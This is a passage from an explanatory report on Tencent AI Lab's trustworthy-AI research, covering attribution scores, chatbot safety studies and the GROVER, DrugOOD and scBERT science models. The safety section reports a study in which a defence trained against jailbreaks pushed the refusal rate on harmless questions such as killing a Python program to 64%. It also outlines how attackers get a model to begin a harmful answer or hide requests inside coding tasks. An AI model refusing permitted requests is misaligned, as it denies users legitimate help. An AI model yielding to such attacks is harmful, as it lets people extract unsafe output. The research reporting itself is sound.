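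The main objection to all such scores is that they may not reflect how the model computes its answer, because they depend only on its outputs. In the example, one model might add 4 for the first feature, 2 for the second and a bonus of 4 for the pair. Another might look up the same four possible answers in a table. Both would get Shapley values of 6 and 4. Removing a feature is also difficult when a model needs a value for every input. An analyst who substitutes another value may create an impossible combination, such as a husband who has never married.

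The scores show which inputs made a difference to the output. That may be all a person needs to find a wrong entry in their record and challenge a decision, and it works even if the model's owner keeps the internals secret. But the scores don't help a researcher who wants to know what happens inside the model, which is the "black-box" problem that Tencent Research Institute promised to solve.

### Language-model safety

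By 2023 some of the lab's researchers were studying chatbot safety. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built XSafety, a set of 2,800 test prompts in each of ten languages. Tu and another author worked at the lab, and three more had been interns there. The prompts cover 14 kinds of safety problem, including insults, crime and attempts to override instructions. Most came from a Chinese collection. The team removed items specific to China, and professional translators then corrected machine translations of the rest.

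All four models the lab tested were less safe in other languages than in English. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of English prompts, 8.1% of Chinese prompts and 37.4% of Bengali prompts. Across the four models, the average unsafe rate was 8.0% for English and 22.9% for the other languages. ChatGPT also did most of the grading and agreed with human graders 88.5% of the time, so small differences mean little. The gap remained when people graded 4,000 answers from two of the models, with ChatGPT's unsafe rate ranging from 2.3% in English to 10.6% in Japanese.

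Telling ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language cut unsafe answers from 16.8% to 9.7%, averaged over four languages and three difficult topics. The effect was large in Russian and small in Japanese, and the researchers did not consider the problem solved. Companies have since replaced these models, so the rates are of historical interest.

The next year Yuan and colleagues (2024), again a team of lab staff and interns, studied the point in a response at which chatbots refuse, in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. They put 800 harmful requests to Meta's LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, using six kinds of attack. The model refused within its first five tokens (words or fragments of words) 441 times, and later than that only twice. An attacker who could get it to begin a harmful answer therefore nearly always succeeded. The team traced this to the training examples, in which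 refusals almost always come at the start of the response.

To fix this, they placed the beginning of a harmful answer, of random length, before a safe one, so that the model learned to switch to a safe answer partway through. They also trained the model to produce "sorry" at every point in a harmful answer. On the base version of LLaMA3-70B, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 70.6% with standard safety training to 8.8% with the new method. An attack that hides the request in a programming task still worked 21.5% of the time, down from 86.0%. They also tested crime-related prompts from XSafety in five languages and reported that the protection extended to those languages, although they had trained only in English.

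Average scores for mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness barely changed, from 81.9 to 81.4. But the refusal rate on harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program, rose from 18.8% to 64.0%, a serious problem that these tests did not detect. Adding 200 such questions to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 18.0%, while the attack success rate rose to 13.2%. The added questions came from the same collection as the test questions, so the fix may work less well on unfamiliar ones. The experiments covered only single exchanges. Neither this study nor the multilingual one tested Tencent's Hunyuan.

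Researchers elsewhere have since attributed the unnecessary refusals to harmless wording in the harmful requests used for training (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*). A model learns to refuse requests that contain this wording, even innocent ones. They propose accounting for these triggers during safety training, which is more targeted than adding a general set of borderline questions.

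## What did the lab's science research show, and does it bear on trust?

A model can be useful to scientists without being trustworthy. A chemist choosing among a million molecules benefits from a model that ranks them better than chance, even if it is often wrong and nobody knows why, because laboratory tests will catch many of its mistakes. Research supports a claim of trustworthiness only if it also tests how well the model performs on unfamiliar or faulty data, whether its confidence is justified, or whether its explanations are correct.

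By that standard, Tencent AI Lab's DrugOOD project is the most relevant to trust, although it mainly found that models failed. GROVER, a model of molecules, mostly showed better accuracy. The scBERT paper presented its model, which identifies cell types, as both robust and interpretable, but other researchers have since questioned parts of that case. Tencent's ESG reports featured different science projects, including the lab's work on surgical navigation and pathology slides.

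### GROVER

*Self-Supervised Graph Transformer on Large-Scale Molecular Data* (Rong, Bian and colleagues, 2020) introduced GROVER, a large graph neural network for predicting the properties of molecules. Six of the seven authors worked at the lab. Measuring a property such as toxicity takes laboratory work, so labelled data is scarce, and models trained on little data do poorly on new kinds of molecule. To address both problems, the researchers pretrained GROVER on molecules without any measured properties, then trained it further on a small labelled dataset for each property.

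Pretraining consisted of two tasks whose answers software could work out from a molecule's structure. In one, the model predicted the surroundings of an atom or bond. A carbon atom with a double bond to nitrogen and a single bond to oxygen, for example, had its own label, one of 2,518 for atoms. Earlier researchers had trained models to predict only the type of a hidden atom. Rong and colleagues thought this taught the models too little because molecules contain so few types of atom. In the other task, the model predicted which of 85 functional groups a molecule contained. Functional groups are small clusters of atoms that chemists use to predict how a molecule will behave.

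The network first passes information between neighbouring atoms, then combines information from the whole molecule using attention, which weighs every atom against every other. During training, the researchers randomly varied how many steps information could travel between neighbours. This slightly worsened the fit to the training data but improved results on molecules the model had not trained on.

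The larger of two versions had 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The team trained it on about 10 million molecules, using 250 graphics processors for four days. It beat the best earlier result on all 11 benchmarks. The relative improvement averaged 6.1% overall, 10.8% on tasks that involved predicting a number and 2.2% on those that involved predicting a category. The benefit was greatest on a dataset of only 642 molecules, where the error in predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in water fell from 2.03 to 1.54. Pretraining itself improved results on all six category tasks.

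Some of the other gains were small. On one toxicity benchmark, the ranking score, for which 50 again means guessing, rose from 82.6 to 83.1. GROVER's score varied by about 2.5 points depending on how the researchers divided the data, so this difference means little. On drug side effects, GROVER set a record of 65.8. Given one drug that causes a side effect and one that doesn't, a model with this score ranks them correctly about two times in three, which isn't accurate enough for a doctor to rely on.

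GROVER's tests have some bearing on reliability. Rong and colleagues kept molecules with the same scaffold, or core structure, together when they split the data, so the model had to make predictions for unfamiliar scaffolds. But they did not report its scores on familiar scaffolds, so the results don't show how much performance it lost on unfamiliar ones. They also did not test whether its confidence matched its accuracy, or try to explain its predictions.

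### DrugOOD

The lab measured that kind of loss two years later. *DrugOOD* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented a set of tests for drug discovery models under distribution shift and software for creating more of them. Seventeen of the 19 authors worked at the lab, including Bian Yatao and Wu Bingzhe, who both took part in its trustworthy AI forum that March.

The models had to predict whether a molecule would be active or inactive against a protein. The data came from ChEMBL, a public database of results from published drug experiments. Ji and colleagues grouped the molecules by assay (the laboratory test that produced the result), scaffold, number of atoms, target protein, or family of target proteins. For each grouping, they sorted the groups and put about 60% of the data in a training set, 20% in a tuning set and 20% in a final test set. When they sorted by number of atoms, for example,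 the training set had the larger molecules and the final test set had the smaller ones. They also held back some molecules from the training groups to measure performance on data from familiar groups.

The table gives the ranking scores for ordinary training on the cleanest data.

| What was new in the final test | Familiar groups | Unfamiliar groups |
|---|---|---|
| Assay | 89.6 | 72.0 |
| Scaffold | 87.2 | 69.5 |
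| Number of atoms | 92.4 | 67.5 |
| Target protein | 90.7 | 68.9 |
| Protein family | 89.9 | 72.2 |

The models lost 44 to 59% of their advantage over guessing. They still ranked molecules better than chance, so a laboratory could use them to decide what to test first. But a company that split its data at random would see results like those in the first column, and could get results closer to the second when it moved on to a new kind of molecule. Ji and colleagues gave COVID-19 as an example of an event that suddenly gives drug developers a new target. Before relying on such a model, a laboratory should test it on groups of molecules left out of training and keep checking its predictions by experiment.

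Accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, can fail to show how much worse a model performs on new assays. On the tuning data for new assays, accuracy was 88.8%, almost the same as the 89.1% on familiar assays, but the ranking score fell from 89.9 to 70.3. This can happen when most molecules belong to one class, because a model can be right most of the time by favouring that class.

Five methods that might have reduced the loss did no better overall than ordinary training. One of them, invariant risk minimization, looks for relationships that hold across all the training groups, which is broadly what the lab's later CIGA method aims to do. It scored 57.0 on molecules of unfamiliar size, against 67.5 for ordinary training. It also scored only 69.8 on familiar sizes, so it had failed to learn much of the original task. Ji and colleagues suggested that these methods need many examples per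 group, whereas drug data often has thousands of groups with only a few molecules each.

They also studied noise, dividing the data into three levels. The cleanest, "core", included only results for a single, confidently identified protein, from assays of 50 to 3,000 molecules. The noisiest, "general", had no such requirement for the target and accepted results that gave only an upper or lower limit. In the tests that used molecules alone, the general set had about six times as much data as the core set. The extra data did not make up for the noise, and the score on unfamiliar protein families fell from 72.2 on core data to 68.6 on general data. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar families shrank from 17.7 to 10.6 points, but only because the score on familiar families fell even further. A small gap therefore does not by itself show that a model is robust. The general test data was noisy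 too, so some of the apparent errors may have been wrong labels.

Two choices in the experiments probably lowered the models' scores. In the first three tests in the table, the model received the molecule but not the protein. Different assays often involve different proteins, and a molecule may be active against one and inactive against another, so part of the drop in performance on new assays may reflect this missing information. In the other two tests, the researchers encoded the proteins with a standard BERT model, which Google had trained on English text. A model trained on proteins might have handled new ones better. The main results also came from a simpler graph network than GROVER, so they do not show how much GROVER's pretraining would have helped.

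These limits affect the size of the loss more than the conclusion, since performance fell in every test. DrugOOD is good evidence that the lab took distribution shift seriously and published unfavourable results. It also let other researchers measure progress, and the lab later used it to test CIGA.

### scBERT

scBERT identifies a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Biologists measure this activity with single-cell RNA sequencing, then label the cells, for example as different kinds of immune cell, before studying a tumour or other tissue. The model's 2022 paper is *scBERT as a large-scale pretrained deep language model for cell type annotation*. The lab's healthcare group released the code, and Yao Jianhua of the lab was one of the authors.

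scBERT's design follows BERT, which learned language by filling in missing words. scBERT learned to fill in hidden gene activity values in 1.12 million cells, then trained on labelled cells for each annotation task. Its input covers nearly 17,000 genes, with each gene's activity sorted into a few levels. The input also includes gene2vec, an existing set of numerical descriptions of genes based on which ones tend to be active together.

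The scBERT team reported that the model outperformed earlier annotation tools. They also claimed that it was robust to batch effects, which are differences caused by equipment or procedure rather than biology, and that its attention weights made it interpretable. In *Current opinions on large cellular models* (2024), a collection of interviews with model makers, they listed the discovery of new cell types and marker genes among scBERT's uses. A marker gene is one whose activity helps to distinguish a type of cell.

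Khan, Maillo and colleagues (2023), a team at KAUST, a Saudi research university, tested scBERT beyond its original datasets. In *Reusability report*, they found that its performance depended substantially on how evenly the cell types were represented. If 95% of cells belong to common types, a model can score well while missing most of the rare ones, which may be the cells a researcher is looking for. The team reduced the problem by subsampling the data to train on a more balanced selection of cells. Team member Jesper Tegnér told KAUST that their techniques did better than the original study. scBERT is not the only model with this weakness. Naziri (2025), in a master's thesis at York University in Canada, compared it with three similar models and found systematic weaknesses on rare cells.

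Boiarsky, Buendia and Sontag (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Foundation Models*, asked whether such a complex model was necessary. They compared scBERT with logistic regression, a much older method that gives each cell type a score by multiplying every gene's activity by a weight and adding up the results. Their version chose the weights w to minimize

L(w) + λ × sum of |wⱼ|

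where L is the prediction error and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes many weights to zero, so a biologist can see which genes the model uses and how much each one counts.

Boiarsky's code notes (2024) describe the experiments. The researchers trained both models on between 10 and 100% of the available cells, since pretraining should help most when labelled examples are scarce. They also ran scBERT without pretraining, and without gene2vec, to see what each contributed. In further runs, they showed that scBERT's results could be sensitive to training settings and random starting values. They concluded that developers should test large biological models against established simple methods and on harder tasks. In the journal version, *Deeper evaluation of a single-cell foundation model* (December 2024), Boiarsky, Singh and colleagues reported reproducing scBERT's original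 results.

Replying in the same journal, the scBERT team (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argued that scBERT could also recognize cells of a type missing from its training data. The model gives a probability for each known type, and if the highest is too low, it labels the cell "unknown". With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, a cell with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 would be labeled unknown. The team acknowledged that logistic regression could use the same rule, but said its probabilities might be unreliable because simple models often assign high probabilities to wrong labels when the data is unfamiliar. They reported that logistic regression got almost none of the new cell types right, whereas scBERT achieved "high accuracy".

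This is the right kind of argument for trustworthiness, because declining to answer when uncertain is an important part of reliability. But the original scBERT paper reported an accuracy of 0.329 on new cell types, so the model failed to flag about two in three of the cells it should have called unknown. That may be much better than logistic regression, but it isn't high. Part of the difference may also arise because a classifier with no "unknown" option cannot get any of these cells right.

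More recent work weakens the general case for using complex models on unfamiliar cells. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) found that linear methods applied to carefully prepared data matched or nearly matched the best results on several benchmarks. These methods did better than the large models on tasks with cell types and organisms absent from the training data. The comparison does not settle the dispute over scBERT, because classifying new kinds of cell is a different task from flagging them as unknown. Pretraining may not help much on familiar data either. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) describes a study in which pretraining on more than 20 million cells did not improve cell-type predictions once the models had also trained on labelled examples.

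Researchers also had to fix bugs in the released version of scBERT and write missing parts of its code before they could test it for *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* (2026). The lab released a pretrained model and enough code for others to examine its claims, which is more than many companies do, but a hospital or laboratory could not have simply installed and run scBERT.

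The claim about interpretation has had less direct testing. Attention weights show how strongly the model draws on each gene when it processes a cell, and the scBERT team used them to look for marker genes. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examined attention in two similar models, scGPT and Geneformer, using data that included experiments in which biologists had raised or lowered the activity of genes. It found that attention mostly reflected which genes are active together and added no unique information about which genes control others. Two genes may be active together because a third controls both, so a researcher who took attention as evidence that one gene controls another could pursue the wrong gene.

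The same may well be true of scBERT, particularly because gene2vec gives it information about joint activity from the start. This would matter less for finding marker genes, which only have to distinguish a cell type, not control anything. It would still be unclear whether the genes with the most attention determined the model's answer. Researchers could test this by removing genes in order of attention, as Bian and colleagues at the lab had done with input features to test their Variational Index.
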